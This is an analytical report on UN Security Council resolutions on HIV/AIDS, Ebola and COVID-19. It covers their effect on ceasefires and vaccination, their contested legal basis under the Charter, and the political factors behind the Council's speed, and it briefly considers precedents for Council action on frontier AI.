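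This does not show whether Guterres's appeal worked. He addressed every country on the same day, and Mehrl and Thurner's method removes anything that affects all countries in the same week, so it would not have detected a drop in fighting that was equal everywhere. Their data also end two months before the Council acted.

The same problem affects the figures that critics used. The Norwegian Refugee Council counted 661,000 people displaced by conflict between 23 March and 15 May 2020 (reported in New Statesman, 2020). This shows that wars continued, but not whether more people would have fled without the appeal. Researchers could partly test the resolution by comparing conflicts on the Security Council's agenda, where the Council demanded a ceasefire, with those where it only asked for a pause. However, the two groups differ in many other ways, and none of these studies attempted the comparison.

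### A ceasefire for vaccines

The Council adopted its second COVID-19 resolution much faster than its first. Joe Biden had reversed the American withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2021, his first day as president, which removed the previous year's main obstacle. Britain circulated a draft on 18 February, and the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2565 eight days later, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19 vaccines* (2021).

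The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 26 February 2021 from the President of the Security Council* (2021) contains the full text of the resolution. Members acknowledged in the introduction that their July demand "was not fully heeded", and repeated it with the same exemption for operations against terrorist groups. In July they had only called for a humanitarian pause, but now they demanded one so that health workers could deliver vaccines in areas of armed conflict. They did not say how long it should last.

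Much of the rest concerned vaccine supply. The Council called for full funding of COVAX, the international scheme for getting vaccines to poorer countries, and invited richer countries to donate doses, without saying how many. It also asked governments to include refugees, detainees and people living under armed groups in their vaccination plans. The International Committee of the Red Cross estimated that more than 60 million people lived in areas outside government control.

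The Council came closest to enforcement when it promised to review particular cases in which armed groups were blocking vaccination, and to consider further measures. But the members had weakened the reporting that might have alerted them to such cases. In its first draft, Britain asked the Secretary-General for a report every 90 days, but the members settled on reports "frequently and as necessary". Over the next year they met twice to discuss the resolution, both times in private.

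For most of 2021, there was little vaccine to deliver even where fighting stopped. In January, the head of the WHO said that richer countries had already administered 39 million doses while one low-income country had received 25 doses, according to Security Council Report's *COVID-19*. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but had delivered only about 136 million by late July. Security Council Report's *December 2021 Monthly Forecast* (2021), citing the head of Gavi, one of the organizations that ran COVAX, attributes the shortfall to export bans and hoarding by rich countries as well as general shortages. In mid-November, almost nine months after the resolution, COVAX announced the first delivery from a reserve for people whom national programmes might miss. Under 2 per cent of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen were vaccinated by then.

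As supply improved, other problems became more obvious. An ICRC official told the Council in April 2022 that vaccines had expired on airport tarmacs in Afghanistan, Nigeria and South Sudan, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Delegates Call for Closing Vaccine Equity Gaps in Conflict Zones*. Clinics lacked staff, and many people distrusted the vaccine or had more urgent needs, such as food and water. Countries at war still made progress. The ICRC helped give more than 21 million doses in conflict areas in 2021, and coverage in Ethiopia rose from 4 per cent to just over 20 per cent in the first months of 2022. The officials who reported these gains credited mass campaigns, better-supported clinics and work with local communities.

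There is no good evidence that the resolution brought about any pause in fighting. Security Council Report reviewed the resolution's implementation in December 2021 and again in *COVID-19* (2022), and named no pause either time. Health workers may have arranged local truces that nobody publicized, since publicity can put such deals at risk. But Britain, which had drafted the resolution, told the Council in April 2022 that safe access for aid workers remained "elusive", according to the UK government.

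Pausing fighting for health work was a sound idea. In 2005, health workers vaccinated more than 5 million children in Sudan against polio during three days of truce that the UN had negotiated. International Crisis Group's *A Fresh Chance for the Security Council to Tackle COVID-19* (2021) cites this case and adds that, according to most studies, such pauses work best when people on the ground agree the terms and the fighters see some benefit for themselves. The Security Council's demand to every armed group in the world was far from meeting these conditions.

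### Would a resolution in April have worked better?

International Crisis Group says resolution 2532 was "a dead letter" by the time the Council adopted it, because the governments and armed groups that had responded to Guterres's call for a ceasefire had lost interest. USIP argues that the Council might have changed warring parties' calculations if it had acted when fear of the virus was highest. It cites the Council's quick resolution on Ebola in 2014, which encouraged other countries to help.

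The dates support part of this argument. The Philippine government let its truce lapse in mid-April, and the ELN's expired at the end of that month. The Council would have had to act by about mid-April to reach both parties while their truces were in effect. Even the compromise that the United States rejected on 8 May would have come too late.

The truces mostly failed for local reasons that a resolution would not have removed. The Houthis wanted the Saudi-led coalition to lift its blockade of Yemen first. The Philippine government said that the rebels were still attacking its forces. India's government ignored an offer from Maoist rebels, and the Thai military dismissed the separatists' offer as irrelevant. The comparison with Ebola in 2014 is also weak, because the Council was then asking for aid, not a truce. It did call for a truce in the eastern Congo in 2018, without clear effect.

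The Council adopted Resolution 2565 quickly and without a public quarrel, but no known pause in fighting followed. This suggests that speed and unity would not have been enough in April 2020 unless powerful members had also pressed the governments and armed groups they supported. The comparison is imperfect because vaccines were in short supply when Resolution 2565 was adopted.

An early resolution would probably have done little in the largest wars, but it might have prolonged a few of the smaller truces. Colombia was the best candidate because the ELN had largely observed its ceasefire in April, the government wanted a longer one, and the country was already on the Council's agenda. USIP thought that the group had declared its truce partly to win favour abroad, and in April the Council had not yet said anything about it.

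## What legal precedent did the health resolutions set?

A resolution that has little immediate effect can still matter later, because governments and lawyers treat the Council's past practice as evidence of what it may do. The health resolutions are hard to use as evidence because, as Negri points out, the Council did not name the Charter article it was using in resolution 2532 or any earlier health resolution. Lawyers have had to infer the legal basis from the wording, and they disagree about it.

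### Five descriptions of a danger

| Resolution | Subject | How the Council described the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1308 (2000) | HIV/AIDS | "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security" |
| 1983 (2011) | HIV/AIDS | No finding of a threat; the Council only recalls its primary responsibility for peace and security |
| 2177 (2014) | Ebola in West Africa | The outbreak's "unprecedented extent" is "a threat to international peace and security" |
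| 2439 (2018) | Ebola in the Congo | The situation in the country, where there was a war, is a threat to peace and security in the region |
| 2532 (2020) | COVID-19 | "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" |

All five descriptions are in the resolutions' introductions, and the Council did not invoke Chapter VII in any of the five. (Lawyers wrote most of the commentary before the sixth health resolution, on vaccines, in February 2021.)

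Small differences in wording matter because the Charter attaches different powers to similar phrases. If the Council finds a "threat to the peace" under Article 39, it can go on to impose sanctions or authorize force. The words it used about COVID-19 come instead from Article 33, in Chapter VI, and the phrase it used about Ebola in 2014 matches neither article exactly. The wording therefore affects whether governments received an order or advice, and what the Council could do to those that ignored it.

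The Council went furthest in 2014, when it called an Ebola outbreak itself a threat, but in 2018 it declined to do so for another Ebola outbreak. According to Security Council Report's *Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC)* (2018), Ethiopia and Sweden had copied the 2014 wording into their first draft on the Congolese outbreak. They withdrew the paragraph because several states thought it unjustifiably broad and wanted to treat Ebola as part of the country's security situation. Some members also worried that the Congolese government would see the resolution as interference, and the final text reaffirms the country's sovereignty.

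The Council later combined work on Ebola with Chapter VII measures. Villarreal cites resolution 2463 of 2019, which extended the mandate of the peacekeeping mission in the Congo and included an arms embargo on armed groups. But the war was the threat that justified those measures.

### Pobjie's argument for a wider mandate

Pobjie has made the most detailed case that the health resolutions changed the law. She starts by distinguishing a "threat to the peace" from the broader category of a "threat to international peace and security", or a situation "likely to endanger" it. Many scholars, and the Council itself, tend to blur the two. The broader category includes every threat to the peace, but also dangers too remote or too mild to justify sanctions or force. The Council often chooses between the two labels for political reasons.

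The broader category matters because of Article 24(1), in which the member states give the Council primary responsibility for "international peace and security". Some lawyers read this as a general statement of the Council's importance and think its actual powers are set out elsewhere, but Pobjie reads it as a grant of authority. Article 24(2) refers to "specific powers" in other chapters, which suggests that the Council also has general ones, and lawyers agree that its list of chapters is incomplete.

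Pobjie argues that the meaning of "international peace and security" can change. In 1950 the jurist Hans Kelsen took "international peace" to mean the absence of force between states. But the International Court of Justice has said that treaties founding an organization should be read more flexibly than ordinary treaties, and the law of treaties allows interpreters to consider how a treaty has been applied since its adoption. The Council's practice carries considerable weight because each UN body decides in the first instance what falls within its powers. It carries more weight when no Council member votes against a text and the wider UN membership accepts it. The rule that a permanent member's abstention is not a veto became law in much the same way.

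On this view, the health resolutions count as practice. Pobjie relies on resolutions 1983, 2177, 2439 and 2532, all adopted unanimously. She concludes the Council now accepts that a disease can endanger international peace and security, at least where it worsens violence or instability. She is cautious about how far this goes, because the practice is mixed and the Council retreated in 2020 from its 2014 position.

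Finally, Pobjie argues that the Council can bind states over any danger within its mandate, even one that falls short of a threat to the peace. Article 25, which makes the Council's decisions binding, is not in Chapter VII. In 1970 the Council declared South Africa's continued presence in Namibia illegal without invoking Chapter VII, and the Court advised a year later that states had to treat it as illegal. The Court also found that the Council has implied powers to carry out its responsibilities under Article 24. The Council could not use these general powers to impose sanctions or authorize force. A government that disobeyed a binding decision would be breaking the Charter, but the Council could not punish it without a finding under Article 39.

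The argument is convincing on what the Council may discuss and request. All fifteen members voted for each text, and few other states objected. The argument is weaker on the two AIDS resolutions. Pobjie leaves out resolution 1308 because its measures were about peacekeepers, but includes resolution 1983 because the Council recalled its primary responsibility for peace and security there, which she takes as an implicit finding of a threat. Yet the Council mentioned the same responsibility in resolution 1308, and the measures in resolution 1983 also dealt largely with peacekeeping. Without resolution 1983, the practice consists of one clear finding about a disease, one about a war and one deliberately weaker statement about a pandemic.

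The claim about binding orders depends much more on the Namibia opinion than on anything the Council did about disease. It also meets political resistance. Pobjie quotes the legal scholar Nigel White, who criticizes what he calls a Western insistence that only Chapter VII resolutions bind. If Western governments hold that view, three permanent members would probably reject her conclusion.

### Was the global ceasefire an order?

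Pavone reads resolution 2532 as a recommendation under Article 36, which lets the Council suggest ways of settling a dispute or a similar situation. He points to the phrase from Article 33 and to the verbs "demands" and "calls upon", and cites a study which found that ceasefire resolutions under Chapter VI do not bind the parties. He regrets this because the Council could have used Article 40, which lets it call for provisional measures to stop a situation getting worse, and then threatened sanctions against those who kept fighting.

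One difficulty with this reading is that Article 36 covers procedures for settling disputes, such as mediation or a court case, and resolution 2532 recommended none. Pobjie cites the commentator Thomas Giegerich, who argues that resolutions of this kind can rest only on the Council's general power under Article 24. Even so, Pobjie calls it only "possible though unclear" that the ceasefire demand was binding, so she and Pavone are closer on this resolution than their theories suggest.

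Negri argues that when a resolution's introduction sounds like Chapter VI but its numbered paragraphs contain a Chapter VII measure, lawyers should give more weight to the numbered paragraphs. She thinks the 2020 demand for an immediate ceasefire falls squarely within Article 40. The Council had used that article to impose a binding ceasefire before. In 1948, as *The UN Security Council and International Law* recounts, it ordered a ceasefire in Palestine and gave the parties in Jerusalem 24 hours to comply. The Council named Article 40 and used the word "ordered" in 1948, but it did neither in 2020.

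In the Namibia opinion the Court called for reading each resolution case by case, and the terms of this one are mixed evidence of whether it was binding. "Demands" is a strong verb, but in the text attached to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 1 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020), "decides" appears only in the closing formula about remaining seized of the matter. The Council invoked no article and threatened no consequences. The negotiations give some support for reading the demand as binding, because Russia and the United States insisted on exempting counter-terrorism operations, which they would have had less reason to do if they thought it had no force. But they may also have been protecting themselves from criticism, which a recommendation can bring as easily as an order. On balance, the ceasefire demand might have been binding, but the 90-day pause, which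 the Council only "called upon" fighters to observe, almost certainly was not.

### Did the Council find a threat to the peace in 2014?

Lawyers disagree about resolution 2177. Wilson (2015), in *Collective Security, ‘Threats to the Peace’, and the Ebola Outbreak*, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Infectious diseases as a new threat to international peace and security* both treat it as a finding of a threat to the peace under Article 39. Wilson stresses that the Council has wide discretion. Article 39 does not require an armed attack or even a dispute, and a finding would exceed the Council's powers only in extreme cases. He thinks members had good reasons for this one, given the damage Ebola was doing to countries recovering from war.

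The wording supports this view. "Determine" is the verb in Article 39, and the Council had used the same phrase, "threat to international peace and security", in 1992 when it authorized an American-led force to enter Somalia. This weakens Pobjie's argument, which depends on the phrase meaning something different from a "threat to the peace". She acknowledges that the Council has used the terms inconsistently and suggests that members may sometimes have wanted the ambiguity because they could not agree on Chapter VII.

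On the day of the vote, Opinio Juris' *The UN Security Council Takes up Ebola* (2014) reported that the Council had adopted the resolution under Chapter VI, apparently because of Russian concerns. The resolution does not mention Chapter VI, so this is at best a report of what members intended. Burci and Quirin (2014), in *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations*, took a middle position that fits the text better. They thought the finding pointed to Chapter VII, but noted that it appeared only in the introduction and that no enforcement followed. They also doubted that enforcement would have helped much against an epidemic.

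The disagreement over whether resolution 2177 contains an Article 39 finding made little difference to the Ebola response, since the Council only encouraged and urged governments to act, but it matters more for the precedent. If the resolution contains such a finding, the Council has already accepted that a danger with no attacker can allow it to use sanctions and force. Otherwise, it has accepted only that such a danger falls within its responsibilities. Lawyers on both sides accept this narrower point, so a government can safely cite the resolution for it.

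### Objections to widening the mandate

Some lawyers fear that the Council will displace the WHO. Maurizio Arcari and Paolo Palchetti, whom Pobjie quotes, asked in 2014 whether the Council's growing reach would strengthen the agency or threaten it. The Ebola resolutions are fairly reassuring. In 2014 the Council recognized the WHO's "central role", and in 2018 it asked UN bodies to work "within the overall coordination of WHO". Burci and Quirin saw a sensible division of labour, in which the WHO handled the technical side and the Council handled the consequences for peace. Both had worked in the WHO's legal office, which Burci headed, so they had good reason to notice a takeover, although they were writing in a personal capacity.

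The Council did not name the WHO in 2020. Pavone sees a possible advantage in this, since it could leave health work to the agency and the General Assembly while the Council dealt with wars. But the omission came from the quarrel between the United States and China, so it is poor evidence that members had agreed to divide the work this way.

A wider mandate also gives more power to the five permanent members. When a subject moves to the Council from a body where all states have an equal vote, any of the five can block decisions on it. Pobjie accepts that this weakens the Council's legitimacy, but argues that a small body with strong powers can act quickly and fill gaps that others leave. That argument fits the Council's response to Ebola in 2014 much better than its response to COVID-19.

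The law offers few ways to narrow the mandate again. The Council must respect the Charter's purposes and principles, including its protection of matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and it cannot authorize acts such as genocide. But it is unclear what legal effect a decision beyond the Council's powers would have, or whether any court could rule on one directly. In practice the members are the main check, as they were when they rejected the broad formula in 2018.

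The most serious worry is coercion. In 2004 a panel of senior figures advising Kofi Annan proposed that the Council be ready to require compliance with the International Health Regulations and to help set up cordons around an outbreak. Annan said the following year that he was prepared to bring an overwhelming outbreak to the Council's attention. At their 2005 summit, governments called for full implementation of the Regulations but did not take up the idea of the Council enforcing quarantines.

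Critics of securitization warn that governments may respond to a disease with harsh measures that are unjust or make matters worse. Travel restrictions, which Wilson suggests the Council could usefully order to contain an epidemic, are a possible example. A binding order to restrict travel in 2014, when the WHO and the Council were both arguing against general travel bans, could have kept doctors and supplies out of West Africa.

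Villarreal's answer is to bring medical expertise into the Council's work. Without it, he argues, binding measures would risk being "myopic". The Council has had such advice to some extent, as UNAIDS reports informed the AIDS debates and the head of the WHO briefed members before they voted in 2018. It is also somewhat reassuring that the Council did not order any coercive health measures in these resolutions.

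Pobjie's distinction between the two kinds of threat could help here too. If the Council says only that something endangers international peace and security, it can take up the subject without moving towards sanctions, so governments have less reason to resist. In the 1940s the Council was reluctant to call Franco's Spain a threat to the peace, probably because members did not want to have to impose sanctions. But the Council has never consistently distinguished the two terms, and a broad reading of one could easily be applied to the other.

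### What a government could cite for a danger from technology

Resolution 2177 is the best text to cite for a government that wants the Council to take up a technology. All fifteen members agreed that the Ebola outbreak, which involved no attacker and no dispute between states, was a threat to international peace and security. Resolution 2532 extends the precedent to worldwide dangers and to cases where peace is only "likely" to suffer. Pobjie expects the meaning of international peace and security to change as technological advances create new threats, but this is a scholar's interpretation that the Council has not endorsed in its health resolutions. France has separately argued that frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models, is within the Council's mandate.

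The health resolutions also offer some precedents for what the Council might ask. In 2014 the Council called on airlines and shipping companies to keep their routes open, which Opinio Juris described as part of the Council's growing engagement with bodies other than states. A government could cite this call when proposing that the Council address technology companies. In resolution 2439, the Council encouraged the Congolese government and the WHO to make their daily reports more accurate and transparent, which a government could cite when proposing better reporting of AI incidents. Both were requests, so neither shows that the Council can compel a company or a government to act.

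Opponents could fairly reply that each disease had already done great harm when the Council acted. Resolution 1983 opens with a toll of more than 25 million deaths (United Nations, 2011), and the findings on Ebola and COVID-19 both refer to the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreaks. The forecasts in these resolutions were about unrest that might follow from an existing epidemic. The Council would be going a step further if it acted on a technology that experts expect to become dangerous but that has not yet caused comparable damage.

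The Council also tied each disease to something it already dealt with, such as peacekeeping, civil unrest or war. A government seeking Council action on AI would therefore have to explain how the technology could lead to conflict or instability, and could not rely on the size of the possible harm alone. Opponents could add that Colombia objected to the broad formula in 2014 and several states did in 2018.

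None of these texts obliges the Council to act. Article 24 refers to the Council's "duties", and a government could fairly argue that the Council should not ignore a grave danger within its mandate. But the Council decides whether a threat exists, and no court has an established way to make it meet or adopt a resolution. A WHO emergency declaration does not oblige the Council to act either, and the Council has taken no action on some Ebola outbreaks. A permanent member can agree that a subject is within the Council's mandate and still veto any draft resolution on it.

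## What decides how fast the Council acts?

The law allows the Security Council to act on an epidemic but never requires it to. The Council adopted a resolution 41 days after the WHO declared an international emergency over Ebola in 2014, and 153 days after the WHO did so over COVID-19. The law cannot explain this difference, so the explanation has to be political. The size of the difference also depends on the date from which the days are counted.

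### Counting the days

| Vote | From the first report or event | From the WHO's emergency declaration | From a political starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS (1308), 17 July 2000 | About 19 years, from June 1981 | No such procedure existed | 189 days, from the first Council meeting on 10 January 2000 |
| Ebola (2177), 18 September 2014 | 179 days, from notice to the WHO on 23 March | 41 days, from 8 August | 20 days, from the three presidents' letter of 29 August |
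| Ebola (2439), 30 October 2018 | 90 days, from the Congolese declaration of 1 August | 260 days before it, on 17 July 2019 | No clear date |
| COVID-19 (2532), 1 July 2020 | 183 days, from 31 December 2019 | 153 days, from 30 January | 100 days, from the ceasefire appeal of 23 March |
| Terrorism (1373), 28 September 2001 | 17 days, from the attacks of 11 September | Does not apply | 16 days, from the Council's first resolution on the attacks |
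| Weapons of mass destruction (1540), 28 April 2004 | No single event | Does not apply | 218 days, from President Bush's speech of 23 September 2003 |
| Climate draft, vetoed on 13 December 2021 | No single event | Does not apply | 81 days, from the open debate of 23 September |

The gap between 41 and 153 days shrinks to four days if the count begins with the first report of each outbreak, which Goodwin dates to 31 December 2019 for COVID-19. The WHO took 138 days to declare an emergency in 2014 and 30 days in 2020, so counting from the declaration makes the Council look faster in 2014.

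The commonly cited figure of 100 days for COVID-19 excludes the 53 days before Guterres's appeal, and the figure of 189 days for HIV/AIDS excludes nearly nineteen years of the epidemic. The 2018 resolution was the fastest of the health cases on both health measures.

The WHO's declaration is the fairest starting point for judging the Council alone, since members could hardly claim to be unaware of an epidemic after it. But it can be used for only two of the four epidemics. Delays of similar length also did very different amounts of harm. West Africa had just over 5,000 recorded Ebola cases when the Council voted in 2014, while COVID-19 had killed more than 500,000 people when the Council voted after almost the same number of days.

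### Three cases outside health

The Council acted much faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than it did in any of these epidemics. Willetts, in *Documents on the United Nations Response to the Terrorist Attack*, dates its first resolution on the attacks to 12 September. On 28 September it met at 10:50 p.m., adopted resolution 1373 unanimously and finished at 10:53, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001).

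This resolution was also far more demanding than any of the health resolutions. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council required all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' funds and deny terrorists safe haven. It set up a committee and called on every government to report to it within 90 days. Goodwin describes such measures as "quasi-legislative" because they bind every state indefinitely and each state must then write them into its own law. The United States drafted the resolution, according to International Information Programs, a US government news service.

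Resolution 1540 was similarly sweeping but took seven months. It requires states to adopt laws and controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. According to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*, the American government spent nearly three months on its draft, another three persuading the other permanent members and a final month on the elected members. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* confirms that the five permanent members debated the draft for months before the others saw it.

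China used those months to get the word "interdiction" removed, because it distrusted an American-led coalition that intercepted arms shipments at sea. Pakistan, an elected member, had more to fear because it had nuclear weapons but had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and investigators had just exposed a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leader of its nuclear weapons program. Pakistan won a promise that the resolution would apply only to the future, and a change so that the text called only on states that had joined arms control treaties to carry them out. American officials were also in a hurry, because Pakistan was due to take over the Council presidency in May.

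Like China in 2020, Pakistan feared that a resolution would be used against it, but Pakistan had no veto. The United States formally submitted its draft on 24 March 2004, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Nonproliferation Resolution Advances at UN*, and the Council adopted the revised text 35 days later, with Pakistan voting in favour.

Many governments disliked the idea of fifteen states making law for the rest. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, even these governments accepted the need for action, partly because negotiations on a nuclear terrorism treaty had stalled in the General Assembly. Nobody had to be convinced that weapons were the Council's business, and in *Resolution 1540* (2004) the Council affirmed that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was a threat to international peace and security.

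The climate draft of 2021 asked for much less and failed. Two elected members, Ireland and Niger, sponsored it. They wanted the Secretary-General to report within two years on how climate change affected security in places already on the Council's agenda, and to include climate risks in the UN's plans for preventing conflict. They also wanted relevant staff in UN peace operations to receive training, within existing budgets. Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) calls the text "relatively modest".

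Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021) describes the negotiations. At a meeting on 11 October, twelve of the fifteen members supported the draft and asked for only minor changes. China, India and Russia doubted that the Council should deal with climate change at all, and Russia said it would not engage further on the text. When the sponsors set an end-of-November deadline for objections, the three sent nearly identical letters. They argued that the UN climate convention, to which almost every state belongs, was the proper forum, and that there was "no clear scientific background" for treating climate change as a security matter. The sponsors dropped a proposal for a special envoy but still could not persuade the three.

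On 13 December the draft received twelve votes in favour, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against it, and China abstained. The draft had 113 co-sponsors. Kenya voted for it but had declined to co-sponsor because it saw great risks in passing such a text without broad agreement, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*.

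Ireland and Niger's text on climate change went from debate to vote in 81 days, quicker than the negotiation over COVID-19. However, it was based on a German draft that never reached a vote in 2020 because China, Russia and the United States resisted it. The Council had first debated climate change in 2007, and counting from then gives more than fourteen years without a resolution.

Niger's ambassador, Abdou Abarry, asked why the Council could adopt a resolution on COVID-19 but not on climate change. One answer is that in 2020 the Council asked mainly for a ceasefire, while the climate draft would have made climate change a general and lasting part of its work. The objectors' proposals fit this explanation. Russia offered a statement on the Sahel that mentioned climate change, and China suggested that the Council continue to deal with climate issues country by country. India and Russia also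 feared that the Council might later use coercive measures, although the draft contained none.

### Which causes fit the cases?

| Case | Permanent member led | Permanent member blamed | Affected states agreed | UN mission in place | Technical authority accepted | Narrow request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS, 2000 | United States | No | Divided | Several | Yes | Yes |
| Ebola, 2014 | United States | No | Yes | In Liberia | Yes | No |
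| Ebola, 2018 | No | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19, 2020 | France, with Tunisia | China | China resisted | In some countries | The United States rejected the WHO | Yes |
| Terrorism, 2001 | United States | No | Yes | No | Not at issue | No |
| Weapons, 2004 | United States | No | Pakistan had doubts | No | Not at issue | No |
| Climate, 2021 | No | Not directly | Divided | In some countries | Disputed on security | Yes |

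**A narrow request** is the least convincing explanation for fast action. The Council's quickest resolution was among its most sweeping, while one of the narrower texts was long delayed and another was vetoed. That doesn't mean asking for less slows the Council down, because sponsors often cut a text when they already face resistance, as the Americans did over AIDS and Ireland and Niger did over the climate envoy. Narrow requests therefore tend to occur in the hard cases, and the comparison cannot show how these drafts would have fared if their sponsors had asked for more.

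**A UN mission in place** is not generally necessary, since the Council had none to protect when it acted on terrorism and weapons. It may matter more for disease. In 2018, when the UN had a long-standing mission in the Congo, two elected members were able to lead the Council's response to the outbreak there. But every epidemic the Council has acted on affected at least one country with a UN mission, so there is no health case without one for comparison.

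**Leadership by a permanent member** helps, but it does not guarantee fast action. By late March 2020 France was trying to get agreement on a ceasefire, and the Council did not agree until July. The United States led the Council to one resolution in 17 days in 2001 and to another in 218 days from 2003 to 2004. Speed seems to depend on how much the leading government wants the text and what it can offer the others. In September 2001 the United States had just been attacked, partly in the city where the Council meets. In 2003 it had a proposal in a speech, and took nearly three months to write the first draft.

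A sudden shock to a powerful member may therefore also make the Council act faster. It is not enough alone, because New York was also a centre of the COVID-19 outbreak in March 2020 and the Council still acted slowly. By then the United States was accusing China, another permanent member, of causing the pandemic.

The effects of affected states' consent and the absence of blame on the Council's speed are hard to separate. During the Ebola outbreak in 2014, three governments asked for help, no permanent member was blamed, the United States led and everyone accepted the WHO's role. Any one of these conditions might have been enough for the Council to act quickly, or it might have needed all four. Most of them were missing during COVID-19 in 2020, and they were connected, since part of the American complaint against the WHO was that it had trusted China.

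The Council's second COVID-19 resolution comes closest to a controlled comparison. It took eight days from first draft to vote, compared with 71 for the merged French and Tunisian draft of 2020. The disease was the same and questions about China's early conduct remained, but the United States had returned to the WHO. This suggests that the fight over technical authority delayed the 2020 text more than the accusation against China did by itself. The evidence is not conclusive, because Britain could also reuse wording that members had accepted in July, and the new American administration wanted better relations with the UN in general.

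The climate case shows that a draft can fail even when no permanent member is directly accused. Goodwin argues that a veto is more likely over non-traditional threats, because a permanent member can use it to deny that an issue is a security matter at all, as well as to block a particular measure. That describes Russia's position in 2021 well. But Russia accepted a general resolution on AIDS in 2000, after refusing to speak at the first meeting, so a member that doubts the Council's mandate does not always use its veto. It also has to care enough about the issue to take the blame for doing so.

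Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of six causes, particularly when the causes often occur together. The sample also includes only subjects that reached a vote. The WHO declared international emergencies over swine flu in 2009, Zika in 2016 and mpox in 2022, and the Council adopted no resolution on any of them. The Council's typical response to a health emergency may well be to do nothing, perhaps because members see no danger to peace and leave the matter to the WHO.

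Despite these difficulties, the best-supported pattern is that the Council moved quickly when no permanent member had a strong reason to object. It could move faster still when a permanent member badly wanted a resolution, but this is less certain, since Ethiopia and Sweden, both elected members, got one adopted reasonably quickly in 2018.

### What the study of civil wars adds

Research on civil wars avoids some of these problems because it can include many more cases, including those the Council ignored. *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub, 2020) studied 276 episodes of civil conflict between 1990 and the end of 2016. It counted the days from when each episode became active, meaning at least 25 deaths a year, to the first formal Council meeting about it. Just under 30 per cent ever got a meeting, and the average time was a little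 over three years. The Council met on Libya within six days in 2011 but took more than ten years to meet on the war in Uganda.

Binder and Golub used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. Here a conflict "survives" as long as it stays off the agenda. The method estimates the rate at which conflicts still off the agenda reach it at any given moment, and how much that rate rises or falls with other factors. It can include conflicts that ended without a meeting, which a simple average of waiting times would have to leave out.

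The permanent members' interests slowed the Council. When two or more of them had an alliance with the country at war, the rate at which its conflict reached the agenda was about 70 per cent lower. When the country bordered a permanent member, the rate was 80 per cent lower. Large arms sales by permanent members had a similar effect, and so did trade after the first few weeks. Binder and Golub infer that the permanent members try to keep the UN out of places they regard as their own business.

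These results are striking because no permanent member can veto a meeting. They fit the early weeks of COVID-19 well. The Council adopted its resolution 153 days after the WHO's declaration, and the first 70 of those days passed before it held a meeting on the pandemic. The veto cannot formally account for any of those 70 days. China's influence, and the other members' reluctance to confront it, probably delayed the meeting.

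The Council also acted faster when people suffered more, though this effect was smaller. An extra 212 civilian deaths in a year raised the rate at which the Council acted by about 67 per cent, and large refugee flows also raised it after a delay. Deaths in battle had no clear effect. Among the epidemics, the number of deaths is a poor guide to how fast the Council acted. It acted on the Congolese outbreak after fewer than 200 deaths and on AIDS after many millions.

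Elected members mattered more than most accounts of the Council suggest. When at least four of them were allied with the country at war, the rate at which the Council acted roughly tripled. When elected members differed widely in general outlook, the rate fell by about a third. Differences among the permanent five also slowed action at first, but in most of the models that effect faded within months. Elected members also mattered in 2020, when nine of them secured the first meeting on COVID-19 with a joint letter.

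*Selective Attention*, a study of armed conflicts from 1989 to 2019, points partly the other way. It too finds that deadlier conflicts get more of the Council's attention, but it also finds that the permanent members differ in how willing they are to involve the Council when their interests are at stake, and that conflicts over which members have divergent interests are more likely to reach the agenda. The two results may be compatible, because Binder and Golub measured how far apart members were in their General Assembly votes on all subjects, which could make any agreement slower, while disagreement over a particular war also gives somebody a reason to raise it.

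Neither study is direct evidence about epidemics, and both concern how issues get onto the agenda rather than how resolutions are adopted. If permanent members' interests delay the Council even at the agenda stage, where no veto applies, the effect on resolutions is probably larger.

### The Emergency Platform

After COVID-19, Secretary-General Guterres tried to reduce the delay without changing how the Council votes. In September 2021 he proposed an "Emergency Platform" for "complex global shocks", which Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* defines as sudden catastrophes with wide-ranging effects that states cannot manage with their own capacities. The platform would convene automatically, to avoid weeks of argument about whether to meet.

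Guterres described the platform in more detail in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), a policy brief for the Summit of the Future. By then he was stressing the platform's limits. According to Kosolapova, who covers the UN for the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), it would be "a set of protocols that could be activated" in a crisis, with no permanent body or staff of its own.

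In September 2024, as governments were finishing the summit agreement, the Stimson Center expected it to leave open who could trigger a platform and how, who would pay for it, and whether relations between governments were good enough to make it work. The center also wanted a way to review which events the UN labeled global shocks. Criticism from governments had already shaped successive drafts of the agreement.

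The Pact for the Future, which governments adopted at the summit that month, kept little of the mechanism, though it addressed the same subject. Under *Action 54(a)*, the Secretary-General is to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response to complex global shocks, "within existing authorities" and in consultation with member states. They must not duplicate the work of the UN's main bodies or of the agencies that already handle emergencies. The text contains no automatic trigger and does not mention a platform.

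Progress since then has mostly been limited to preparatory work. The UN set up an internal task team in the spring of 2025 and by the end of June had prepared a short document that mapped existing mechanisms and proposed definitions. It planned to consult governments in the last quarter of that year. IISD reported that Germany, Namibia and the Secretary-General's office held a briefing on carrying out the whole Pact on 27 February 2026. The General Assembly is due to review the Pact in 2028. As of late 2026, governments do not appear to have agreed on a trigger or a set of protocols for global shocks.

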